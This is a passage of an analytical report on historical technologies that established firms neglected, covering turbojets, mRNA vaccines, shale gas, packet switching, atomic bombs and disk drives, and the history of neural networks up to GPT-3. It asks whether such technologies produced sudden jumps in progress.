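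A company with investors to satisfy can't wait decades for an idea to become useful, though a university sometimes can. Klinger and colleagues open their paper with a passage from a 2017 article about the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a neural network's parameters, was interesting mathematics with few practical results for decades, until faster computers and better engineering made it useful. Tenenbaum hoped the same might happen to his own work, though perhaps not for another couple of decades.

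Arrow advised starting with a wide variety of projects and gradually dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. This would be cheap by 2026 standards. With the $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised, a funder could give 20 directions $50 million each, as much as Adaption Labs received. These trials would rule out some hopeless ideas, but $50 million may not be enough to show whether a method works at the scale of a modern LLM. A direction that did well in the first round would soon need far more money and a great many chips, and would have to get them from investors who could buy more of an LLM company instead.

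## Technologies outside AI that established firms neglected

A first trial of a neglected idea can be very cheap. By 1937 the backers of the first two working jet engines had spent about $20,000 and $30,000 on them, when leading engine makers saw no use for such a machine. What happened next is more useful for forecasting than the low cost. For each technology below, it helps to know what established firms were trying to improve, who turned the new idea down, who paid for it instead, how long it took to reach the crossover, and whether the best available performance jumped at that point.

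### The turbojet

Aircraft of the 1930s had piston engines, much like a car's, that turned propellers. A turbojet draws in air, compresses it, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas escape backwards through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Engine makers competed on power, weight and fuel use at the speeds aircraft then flew, and on those measures the jet looked hopeless. Sanford Moss of General Electric, the leading American researcher on gas turbines before the First World War, gave them up because even his best design burned four times as much fuel as a piston engine of the same power, according to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*. In 1923 the physicist Edgar Buckingham also arrived at a factor of four. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of an American government aeronautics laboratory, quotes his conclusion that there was "no prospect whatsoever" of jet propulsion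 becoming practical.

Buckingham had assumed a top speed of 250 miles per hour, and at that speed much of his pessimism was justified. The share of a jet's power that actually pushes the aircraft along is:

useful share = 2 ÷ (1 + exhaust speed ÷ flight speed)

If the exhaust leaves at 1,200 mph, the useful share of its energy is 34% when the aircraft flies at 250 mph but 59% at 500 mph. Propellers work very well at low speeds but badly once their tips approach the speed of sound. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) cites an estimate that jet transports have a significant advantage only above 450 mph. Buckingham also wrongly assumed that an aircraft turbine would have to be as heavy as the ones in factories.

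In his 1980 book *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution*, the historian Edward Constant called this situation a "presumptive anomaly". Piston engines worked well and were still improving every year, but people who followed the latest aerodynamics could calculate that aircraft would soon be able to fly faster than any propeller could usefully push them. Mowery largely agrees, and adds that most American designers knew a turbojet was feasible but knew too little aerodynamics to see what kind of aircraft could exploit it.

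Established firms neglected the turbojet even though its design was public. Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. The University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* records that the patent was published in April 1931, and that a German trade office in London bought copies and distributed them to research institutes and manufacturers. Whittle let the patent lapse in 1935 because he had found nobody to fund the work. A public lecture in Rome in 1935 also described the swept wing, which made fast jets practical.

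Many qualified people rejected early proposals for jet engines. Mortimer notes in *Thesis on the development of the jet engine* that the government scientist Arnold Griffith advised Britain's Air Ministry in 1929 that Whittle's idea deserved no further attention. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) describes similar refusals in the United States. Douglas Aircraft sent a proposal by one of its engineers, Vladimir Pavlecka, to the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, which forwarded it to MIT. Engineers at both institutions thought that the engine wouldn't work and would have no use even if it did. When Pavlecka approached the US Navy in 1940, an officer asked how the Navy was supposed to fly fire-spitting aircraft from wooden decks.

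Early money for jet engines came from outside the engine industry. Two investment bankers who liked speculative projects backed Whittle's company, Power Jets. In Germany, the aircraft builder Ernst Heinkel, who had never made an engine, hired Hans von Ohain, a physicist in his twenties. Both inventors said their engines first ran in the spring of 1937, although Heinkel later dated von Ohain's first run to September. Heinkel's jet aircraft flew in August 1939, and one with Whittle's engine flew in May 1941.

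By then the established firms were entering the field. Rolls-Royce took little interest at first because its Merlin piston engine was at its peak, according to *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani, Mastrogiorgio and Carignani, 2024). In 1939 the company hired Griffith, who had dismissed Whittle, to work on gas turbines. In January 1943 it took over the factory that was to make Whittle's engine and assigned nearly 2,000 people to prepare the engine for service. General Electric, Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney now lead the world market for jet engines. All three had turned down or ignored the turbojet at some point, and none of them lost much by it.

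Whether jets performed much better than propeller aircraft depends on the measure. Germany's Messerschmitt Me 262 reached 541 mph in 1944, about 70 mph more than the best Allied propeller fighters, but it was unreliable. Russell, reviewing Hermione Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, reports that the Me 262's engine needed an overhaul after 25 hours, compared with 150 for the British Welland. Giffard argues that Germany built jets partly because they were cheap. A jet engine took 700 hours of labour, while a piston engine took up to 3,000. Mortimer found many factual errors in the thesis behind the book, though his complaints mostly concern who deserves credit for inventing the jet.

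The arrival of jets caused hardly any break in the trend of official airspeed records. In November 1945 a British jet, the Gloster Meteor, reached 606 mph, beating a record of 469 mph set in April 1939. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the average gain before 1956 at 16 mph a year, so the Meteor was about two years ahead of the trend. The Fairey Delta 2 made a larger jump in 1956, equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. Jets had been flying for 17 years by then, and the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year from 1956 to 1965.

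Airlines cared about cost, and there the jet arrived without any jump at all. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet of 1952, carried 36 passengers and cost more to run than a contemporary propeller airliner, so airlines charged extra for its speed. After several crashes it left service in 1954. The Boeing 707 followed in 1958. Mowery gives these operating costs for four-engine airliners:

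| Type | Year | Cost per seat-mile |
|---|---|---|
| Piston | 1940 | 3.2 cents |
| Piston | 1953 | 1.8 cents |
| Jet | 1960 | 1.7 cents |
| Jet | 1965 | 1.15 cents |

Costs had been falling by about 4.4% a year in the piston era. At that rate they would have reached 1.3 cents by 1960, so the early jets were a little behind the old trend. But the jets were well ahead of the trend in cruising speed, which had risen from 200 to 300 mph between 1940 and 1953, or nearly 8 mph a year. The Comet cruised at around 450 mph, a gain that would have taken roughly 20 years at the earlier rate.

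The turbojet did surprise one group, the engineers at Langley, an American laboratory whose history is told in *Exploring Unknown Technology*. From 1941 to 1943 they worked on a hybrid in which a piston engine drove a fan inside a duct. The US Army knew about Whittle's engine but kept it secret from them. They learned nothing definite about British jets until the summer of 1943, and nothing about von Ohain's jet until 1944, five years after it had flown.

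### Messenger-RNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from a cell's genes to the machinery that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives a patient's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus itself. In 1987 Robert Malone, a graduate student in California, mixed mRNA with droplets of fat and found that human cells absorbed it and produced the protein.

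Established vaccine makers had methods that worked, such as growing viruses in eggs, and mRNA had obvious faults. Özlem Türeci, a co-founder of the German company BioNTech, says in ScienceNews.dk's *Nobel Prize 2023. From Failure to Salvation* that the molecule was unstable, yielded too little protein and caused inflammation. mRNA was neglected in the sense that it was short of money, but many people were working on it. According to a history from *Nature* that Low (2021) reposted, dozens of academic laboratories and companies pursued the idea and struggled to find the right mixture of fats and nucleic acids.

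The best-known of them is Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania. WIRED's *How mRNA went from a scientific backwater to a pandemic crusher* describes her many rejected grant applications and her failed attempt to raise venture capital in New York. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman published a way to alter the building blocks of mRNA so that it no longer triggered an immune reaction. Three journals had already rejected the paper, one of which considered it "an incremental advancement", according to *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*.

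Karikó and Weissman kept little of the value they created. PharmaVoice reports that they founded a company in 2006, but that after a dispute with their university the rights went to another firm, and eventually to BioNTech and Moderna. Private money came later, with AstraZeneca paying Moderna $240 million in 2013. When Moderna went public in December 2018, investors valued it at about $7.5 billion, though it had no product on sale. This fits Christiano's expectation that investors notice a promising technology some time before it overtakes the old one.

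Vaccines based on mRNA, a neglected direction, overtook other types in 2020, but only by a small margin. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January, and Britain authorised the mRNA vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Britain authorised the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a modified cold virus and no mRNA, on 30 December, only four weeks after the mRNA vaccine. Most of the gain in speed must therefore have come from things the two vaccines shared, such as emergency money and overlapping trials.

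The mRNA vaccines were more effective in their first trials, at around 95% compared with an average of 70% for AstraZeneca's vaccine. They were also much more expensive. In December 2020, a Belgian minister mistakenly posted a price list that showed Pfizer's vaccine at €12 a dose and AstraZeneca's at €1.78.

IFP, a think tank that studies science policy, argues that a lack of resources was the main thing holding mRNA vaccines back, because the American government's Operation Warp Speed solved many design and manufacturing problems within months. Casadevall (2021), in *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science*, emphasizes the earlier research instead. The two views fit different periods. The vaccines of 2020 relied on chemically altered RNA and new kinds of fat bubble that nobody had in Malone's day. Scientific American describes how Weissman's group tried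 many ways of delivering the RNA before settling on one. A billion dollars would probably have saved years in 2010, but in 1990 it would only have made the same long search somewhat faster.

### Shale gas

Shale is a dense rock that holds a great deal of natural gas but lets very little of it flow to a well. By the 1980s, large oil companies had mostly turned away from American land to look for big fields offshore and abroad, where a single well could produce far more. Mitchell Energy, a medium-sized Texan company, needed a new source of gas because it had a contract to supply a pipeline to Chicago and its existing wells were running down. In 1981 it drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale, near Fort Worth.

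For the next 16 years the gas came out too slowly to be profitable. Drillers already knew how to crack rock by pumping in fluid under pressure, but they used an expensive gel. In 1998 a Mitchell engineer, Nick Steinsberger, got better results with little more than water, sand and a lubricant, at a fraction of the price. Chevron had looked at the Barnett in the 1990s and left, and when Mitchell offered itself for sale in 1999 it found no acceptable buyer. Devon Energy bought it in January 2002 for about $3.5 billion and combined Steinsberger's fluid with horizontal wells that ran a long way through the shale.

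Public funding helped Mitchell. Between 1976 and 1992, the US Department of Energy spent around $100 million, depending on what one counts, on mapping shale, testing fractures and drilling horizontal wells. The Gas Research Institute, funded by a charge on interstate gas shipments, helped pay for Mitchell's first horizontal well in the Barnett. Congress also gave a tax credit for gas from rock formations where extraction was difficult. In a 2013 history of the boom for the research institute Resources for the Future, Zhongmin Wang and Alan Krupnick attribute it to several causes, including technology, private ownership of mineral rights and high gas prices.

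Mitchell couldn't do much to stop rivals from copying its idea of pumping water into a well, which is the usual problem for a lone innovator. But the problem was less severe than it might have been, because Mitchell could lease land before rivals knew what the land was worth.

Shale supplied about 2% of American gas in 2000 and more than 20% in 2010. By 2013 it was the largest single source, 32 years after Mitchell's first Barnett well. Shale output grew by nearly 30% a year from 2000 to 2010, and people in the industry reasonably called this a revolution. Total American gas production still fell by 6% between 2000 and 2005, then rose by 18% over the next five years and another 27% over the five after that. The benchmark price dropped from an average of $8.86 per million British thermal units in 2008 to $2.75 in 2012, partly because of the recession. Adjusted for inflation, the 2012 price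 had only returned to around its late-1990s level.

The large companies entered shale later, through acquisitions. In December 2009, ExxonMobil agreed to buy the shale producer XTO Energy for about $41 billion, including debt. ExxonMobil had missed the invention and most of the cheap leases, and entering late was expensive, but the delay didn't endanger the company.

### Packet switching

In the early 1960s Paul Baran wanted a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. He was an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The telephone system reserved a continuous circuit for every call and ran it through a hierarchy of switching centres, which made the centres good targets. Baran proposed cutting each message into short blocks, labelling each block with its destination, and having every node pass it to whichever neighbour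 offered the best route at that moment. His simulations suggested that if each node had three or four links, the network would stay mostly connected even after heavy damage. Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory independently had much the same idea in 1965 and called the blocks packets.

AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American long-distance calls, wanted clear and reliable speech. Its engineers knew that an analogue signal gets worse with every switch it passes through, and Baran wanted to pass messages through many switches. His message blocks were digital, so each node could send out a clean copy. Baran later recalled an AT&T executive telling him that the system couldn't possibly work, and that if it did, the company would not create a competitor to itself. The Air Force was willing to go ahead, but the Pentagon wanted to give the job to an agency with little digital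 experience. Baran thought the agency would botch the work and advised against trying.

A different part of the Defense Department, its research agency ARPA, eventually paid for a packet-switching network. The ARPANET opened in October 1969 over lines leased from AT&T. Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project, later calculated that packet switching needed less transmission capacity but more computing, and that computers became cheap enough to make this worthwhile in about 1969. If he was right, AT&T's refusal in 1964 was sound business, whatever the merits of its reasons. In the early 1970s Roberts offered AT&T the chance to take over the ARPANET, and it declined again, which is harder to justify.

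The crossover took about three decades. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in *Science* in 2011 that the internet carried 1% of the world's two-way telecommunications in 1993, 51% in 2000 and 97% in 2007. There was one real burst along the way. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, found that internet traffic roughly doubled every year through most of the 1990s but grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996. That makes a hundredfold rise where the trend would have given fourfold:

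ln(100 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(2) ≈ 4.6 years of earlier progress

Use of packet networks surged a quarter of a century after the first demonstration, when the World Wide Web gave ordinary people a reason to connect. Telephone companies had time to react, and many did. Several national monopolies in Europe were selling packet services by the late 1970s. When AT&T lost its independence in 2005, the buyer was another telephone company, which took its name.

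### Nuclear weapons

Conventional explosives improved very slowly. Grace estimates that over roughly a thousand years they ranged from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT per kilogram, and that the first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times. The Manhattan Project therefore added 11 doublings to the two made in the previous thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other reasonable readings of the trend.

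The atomic bomb is a less clear case of neglect. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and the British War Office arguably dismissed the idea by seeing no reason to keep the patent secret. But Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium only in December 1938. The US government made its first grant, of $6,000, in early 1940, and by 1945 it had spent about $2 billion, or some $23 billion in 2018 money. Established firms had little time to overlook the bomb, and DuPont, a large chemical company and leading maker of conventional explosives, built the reactors that produced the plutonium.

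Grace lists what she calls late understanding among the features that might explain the jump. By the time physicists knew that a bomb was possible, it was worth an enormous effort. A slower discovery would have allowed time for a poor first reactor, disappointed investors and gradually rising budgets.

On cost there was no jump. AI Impacts estimates the price of explosive power, in 2014 dollars, as follows:

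| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American warheads, 2013 | $400 |

The comparison is rough, since the figures for conventional explosives leave out the casing and the fuse. Still, a general who cared only about cost per ton of explosive power would have had no reason to switch to atomic bombs in 1946. The bomb's advantage was that a single aircraft could carry enough explosive power to destroy a city. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimates that atomic bombing cost about as much per death as firebombing during the war, and a tenth as much by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs. On that measure, the bomb took about as long to become cheaper than firebombing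 as it had taken to build.

### Disk drives

The best-known theory of why good companies miss new technologies comes from computer disk drives. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, set it out in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Drives kept shrinking, from disks 14 inches across to 8 inches, 5.25 and then 3.5, and at nearly every step the leading makers were late. Here is what a maker of 8-inch drives would have seen in 1981, by Christensen's figures:

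| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

The drive maker's customers built minicomputers, which stood in cabinets, so they cared about a drive's capacity and not its size. The smaller drive held less and cost four times as much per unit of storage. It suited desktop computers, which were a tiny market at the time. Start-ups sold it there, improved it, and within five to seven years could supply the minicomputer makers as well.

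According to Christensen, the leaders spent heavily on difficult improvements such as new recording heads, and were generally first to develop them when existing customers wanted the result. They were bad at selling cheap, inferior products to customers they didn't already serve. Seagate, which had led the move to 5.25-inch drives, built prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive in 1985 but shelved them after its main customers showed no interest. By the time it reversed that decision, the start-up Conner Peripherals had sold large numbers of 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers.

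The disk drive industry's record suggests that outsiders have a good chance of upsetting a market. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but IBM had failed or been sold by 1995. However, this upheaval doesn't seem to have caused sudden jumps in progress. Christensen found that the price per megabyte fell to about 53% of its previous level each time the total capacity ever shipped doubled, and this continued through every change in drive size and an almost complete turnover of companies. The invented contest between Harrow and Finch earlier in this report followed the same pattern.

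Critics have since weakened the theory considerably. In a 2014 essay for *The New Yorker*, the historian Jill Lepore objected that Christensen had hand-picked his cases and stopped following them too soon. Seagate, one of his examples of a firm hurt by the arrival of a smaller drive, was still among the world's largest drive makers a quarter of a century later, and had bought Conner in 1996. In her reading, the firms that lasted were good at steady improvement, whether or not they had been first with a new drive size.

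Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory more systematically in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2015. They asked industry experts whether the theory's four conditions held in 77 examples from two of his books. The conditions were that established firms were improving their products, had improved them beyond what customers needed, were able to respond but failed to, and suffered as a result. All four held in only seven cases, or 9%. Some of the firms had faced a change that no firm in their position could have survived.

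Both criticisms are consistent with the falling price per megabyte, but they weaken the idea that established firms predictably overlook opportunities that an outsider can exploit.

### Two alternatives that lost

Magnetic bubble memory, which Bell Labs developed in the late 1960s, stored data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film of garnet. A rotating magnetic field moved the spots past a sensor, so the device had no moving parts to wear out, and it kept its contents when the power failed. It seemed likely to fill the gap between cheap, slow disks and fast memory chips that lost their contents when switched off. Texas Instruments put it on sale in 1977, and Intel had a chip holding a million bits by 1979. National Semiconductor, Rockwell, Hitachi and Fujitsu also worked on it.

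Texas Instruments, National Semiconductor and Rockwell gave up on bubble memory in 1981. It had improved roughly as its backers hoped, but disks had become cheaper, and memory chips had become cheaper and held more data, which closed the gap between the two that bubble memory was meant to fill. It survived for a while in factories and military equipment, where dust and vibration ruined disks.

IBM's attempt was more ambitious. From the mid-1960s it tried to build a computer out of Josephson junctions, cooled by liquid helium to about four degrees above absolute zero. A Josephson junction is a pair of superconductors separated by a very thin barrier, and it can switch in a few trillionths of a second while producing almost no heat. At its height the programme employed more than a hundred people and was partly funded by the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service.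 IBM ended it in 1983 because a fast memory chip was behind schedule and managers expected silicon chips to improve enough to remove most of the junctions' advantage by the time everything worked.

Both projects had a sound physical advantage but lost it as the standard technology improved. Suppose a new technology will be ten times better than today's standard one when it is ready in ten years. If the standard one improves by 25% a year, it will be 9.3 times better by then, and hardly anyone will pay to switch. Investors see the same risk in rivals to LLMs.

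### How often a jump followed

The table gives all eight cases. The dates of crossover are judgements, because different buyers switch at different times.

| Case | What established firms were improving | Who declined it | Who paid early on | First demonstration to crossover | Did the overall measure jump? | Established firms afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbojet | Piston engines | Air Ministry, Pratt & Whitney, US Navy | Two financiers, Heinkel | 1937 to 1944 (fighters) or about 1958 (airliners) | About 20 years in airliner speed, none in cost | Took the market over |
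| mRNA vaccines | Vaccines from viruses and proteins | Grant panels, venture capitalists | Universities, then start-ups | 1987 to 2020 | In speed of development, shared with a rival method; none in price | Pfizer joined early, others late |
| Shale gas | Offshore and foreign fields | Large oil companies | Mitchell Energy, US government | 1981 to 2013 | No | Bought their way in |
| Packet switching | Voice calls | AT&T, twice | US Defense Department | 1969 to about 2000 | Traffic only, 4.6 years | Adopted it |
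| Nuclear weapons | Chemical explosives | British War Office | US and British governments | 1942 to 1945 | About 7,000 years in power per kilogram, none in cost | DuPont helped build them |
| Small disk drives | Capacity for existing customers | Leading drive makers | Start-ups | Five to seven years per size | No | Most failed, Seagate recovered |
| Bubble memory | Disks and memory chips | Nobody important | Bell Labs, Intel and others | Never | No | Dropped it |
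| Josephson computer | Silicon chips | Nobody important | IBM, National Security Agency | Never | No | Dropped it |

Six of the eight technologies succeeded. Shale gas, packet switching and small disk drives advanced slowly. The turbojet made a moderate jump in one measure that passengers noticed, and mRNA shared a jump with a competitor. Only the atomic bomb made more than a century of progress at once, and established firms had barely had a chance to neglect it. In this small group, the usual result of neglect was slow progress, often over about 30 years.

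In the three cases with some kind of jump, a government at war or in a pandemic wanted a result quickly and didn't much mind what it cost. The government also raised spending very fast, which the simple spending model earlier in this report requires for a big jump. Each jump was in speed or power. None was in price, where competing firms feel the most pressure, and the first versions of all three technologies were no cheaper than what they replaced and usually more expensive. This is decent support for the view that competition smooths progress on the measures firms are paid to improve. But the same cases show that other measures can still jump, so the view offers little reassurance if the worrying measure is one of those.

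These cases don't show how often neglected ideas succeed. Historians write about the turbojet because it won, and nobody has counted the engine designs of the 1930s that were rightly rejected. If the five neglected winners apart from the bomb came from a pool of 20 such ideas, a neglected idea has a one in four chance of succeeding, but if the pool held 5,000, the chance is one in a thousand. Bubble memory and the Josephson computer don't help with the estimate, since both were well funded from the start. They show only that an idea with a good physical argument and a large budget can still fail. Neural networks, the most relevant winner, belong to the same biased sample.

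Christensen's disk-drive data come closest to a full count because he followed every firm, not just the famous ones. Between 1976 and 1995, 129 companies entered the industry and 109 of them failed. That failure rate of 84% is close to the 94% of established firms that failed or sold out. However, most entrants were copying a known product, so the figure is better evidence about the disk-drive business than about neglected ideas.

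A more useful pattern for forecasters is that in all five main cases, a backer with a lot of money had joined well before the crossover. The gap was about 11 years for shale, counting from Devon's purchase of Mitchell, and seven for mRNA, counting from AstraZeneca's payment to Moderna. It was five years for jet fighters and about three for the bomb. The two shortest gaps were for secret military programmes, so most of the world had no warning of either.

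## Neural networks as a neglected direction that won

LLMs grew out of a research direction that most AI researchers had given up on. Neural networks lost most of their American funding in the late 1960s, became popular again in the late 1980s, fell out of favor again in the 1990s, and have dominated AI since about 2012. Their history is the closest precedent for a neglected kind of AI overtaking the leading one.

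### Perceptrons and the loss of funding

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. After each mistake, a training rule changes the weights slightly to move the total towards the correct side of the threshold.

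In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that a single layer of such units can't do some very simple things. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, the unit would have to meet all of these conditions:

- neither input on, output 0: 0 ≤ t
- one input on, output 1: w₁ > t and w₂ > t
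- both inputs on, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

If t isn't negative and each weight is larger than t, their sum must also be larger than t, which contradicts the last condition. An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and an output unit combines them into "at least one but not both". But nobody had a good way to train the units in the middle, because the training rule required a correct answer for every unit and people could supply one only for the final output.

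Minsky and Papert doubted that more layers would help. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that they had criticised an early stage of the work as if it were the final result. Most of the field sided with Minsky and Papert. Minsky later said of the thousands of earlier papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those".

Funding had begun to decline before the book appeared, though the book is often blamed for that too. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed two officials from the Office of Naval Research, which was probably Rosenblatt's main backer. The office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions. One of the officials, Marvin Denicoff, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969 because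 he wasn't promising a big practical benefit. Two other leading groups had left the field by then.

Private firms neglected other AI research as well as neural networks. IBM had lost enthusiasm for nearly all of AI by about 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). By one estimate that Olazaran cites, ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974, and it preferred symbolic AI. Arrow hoped that public money would support research that industry ignores, but the main public funder of AI declined to support neural networks.

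More money might not have achieved much. Marshall Yovits, the other official, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff had a theory that any funding programme makes 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years. That rule is sensible for a field that is running out of ideas, but a field can also stall until it gets something from outside, such as faster computers.

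### Backpropagation and the boom of the late 1980s

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that made backpropagation famous. The method trains the middle layers by working out how much each unit contributed to the final error. It starts at the output and moves backwards:

blame for a unit = slope of its response × sum of (connection weight × blame) over the units it feeds

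Backpropagation, the method that now trains almost every leading AI system, uses the slope of each unit's response, so that response must be smooth, unlike the perceptron's sudden switch from 0 to 1. Paul Werbos described the method in a Harvard thesis in 1974, but it went largely unused for 12 years, mainly because so few people were working on networks that needed it.

Researchers and money arrived quickly after 1986. Olazaran cites a count of neural network researchers that grew from 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. A specialist meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, and a conference in 1988 had 2,200. A DARPA study proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years, and the manager responsible called the technology more important than the atom bomb. The agency approved only $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year, while the federal government was spending roughly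 $270 million a year on AI.

No well-known performance record improved sharply in 1986, but useful results soon followed. In 1989 a neural-network program beat all seven rivals in a computer backgammon tournament. Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T trained networks to read handwritten postcodes, and by the late 1990s their system was reading more than 10% of American cheques. Neural networks therefore had paying customers well before their great success, even though the field as a whole was losing interest in them again.

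### The Canadian programme

By the late 1990s many researchers preferred methods such as support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing the boundary with the widest possible margin. These methods worked well with little data, and their training always found the best solution. Training a neural network was slow and sometimes got stuck at a worse solution.

In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. According to CIFAR (2024), the programme aimed to understand how the brain learns and to build machines that learn in similar ways. LeCun was an early member. The programme's budget was tiny compared with what industry spent on computing research, but it kept a scattered group of researchers in contact during a decade when neural networks were unfashionable.

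For most of the quarter-century after 1986, computers were far too slow to train a network like AlexNet, which persuaded the field to adopt neural networks in 2012. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could do at most 1.9 billion a second and would have needed more than eight years. A single top graphics card of 2008 could probably have done it in a month or two, and the labelled images it needed became available in 2009, so AlexNet arrived perhaps three years after it became practical. A larger field might have built the data set and adapted the chips sooner, so neglect may have delayed the advance by more than three years, but probably not by 25.

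### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted images into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right label wasn't among a program's five guesses. Most entrants used hand-designed features, such as patterns of edges, and trained only the final step, which turned those features into labels. AlexNet learned the features as well. Alex Krizhevsky built it with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto, and trained it for about six days on two graphics cards meant for video games.

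| Year | Best error rate | Best error rate without deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% | 26.2% |

The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the established methods seem to have stalled. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did a year later.

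And yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds a jump of only three to six years. It uses an error rate of 16.4%, which AlexNet achieved with the contest's own training images. The 15.3% version, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* quotes, also learned from other ImageNet pictures. On the simplest reading, errors had been falling by 2.4 points a year and should have reached 23.4% in 2012:

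(23.4 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 ≈ 3 years

The jump is four years on a logarithmic scale and six years using 1 ÷ error rate. AI Impacts finds both measures more plausible than the simple version, because reducing the error rate by one percentage point gets harder as the rate falls.

All these figures depend on a rate of progress that comes from two contests. If one assumes instead that the older methods would have remained at 25.8% in 2012, which is roughly what happened, their rate over two years was half as fast and AlexNet's lead was much longer:

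| Scale | Lead over the 2010–2011 trend | Lead over what older methods had achieved by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 years | 8 years |
| Logarithm of error rate | 4 years | 10 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 6 years | 13 years |

Two of the three figures in the last column reach the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses. The higher figures aren't clearly better, because a single poor year for the older methods is weak evidence. There are too few data to tell whether AlexNet was a medium-sized jump or a large one.

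The size of the jump also leaves out most of what made AlexNet important. The best error rate fell by about 9% a year before 2012 and by about 40% a year over the following three years. By 2015 it was 3.6%, below the 5.1% of a careful human. AlexNet also convinced people that the same recipe would work elsewhere, and within a few years that recipe had changed speech recognition, translation and computer Go, effects that a measure based on one contest can't include. But 2012 was an ordinary year for the world economy, so AlexNet isn't much of an objection to Christiano's claim about economic value.

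AlexNet also followed earlier successes with neural networks. Hinton's students had applied deep networks to speech recognition in 2009, and by 2012 Microsoft, Google and IBM were getting good results with them. In 2011 a Swiss laboratory's network had beaten people at recognising traffic signs. The 2012 contest might reasonably have shocked an image recognition researcher, but a well-informed investor could have seen neural networks improving for about three years before it.

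### The transformer and the bet on scale

The transformer, which eight researchers introduced in a Google paper in 2017, was not a neglected idea. Google had a large translation service and wanted to improve it. The leading networks for text were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one word at a time and carry a summary forward. A transformer instead combines information for each word directly from all the other words in view, and calculates from the words themselves how much weight to give each one. During training it processes the whole passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

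On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the transformer scored 28.4, about two points higher than the best combination of earlier models. That was a good result, but it didn't suddenly change translation for Google's users.

Large firms did neglect the possibility of making such a network far bigger and training it simply to continue text. OpenAI, then a much smaller laboratory, tried this publicly, in steps. Its first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published smooth curves showing how a model's predictions improve with model size, data and compute, so rivals could forecast the gains from a bigger model as well as OpenAI could.

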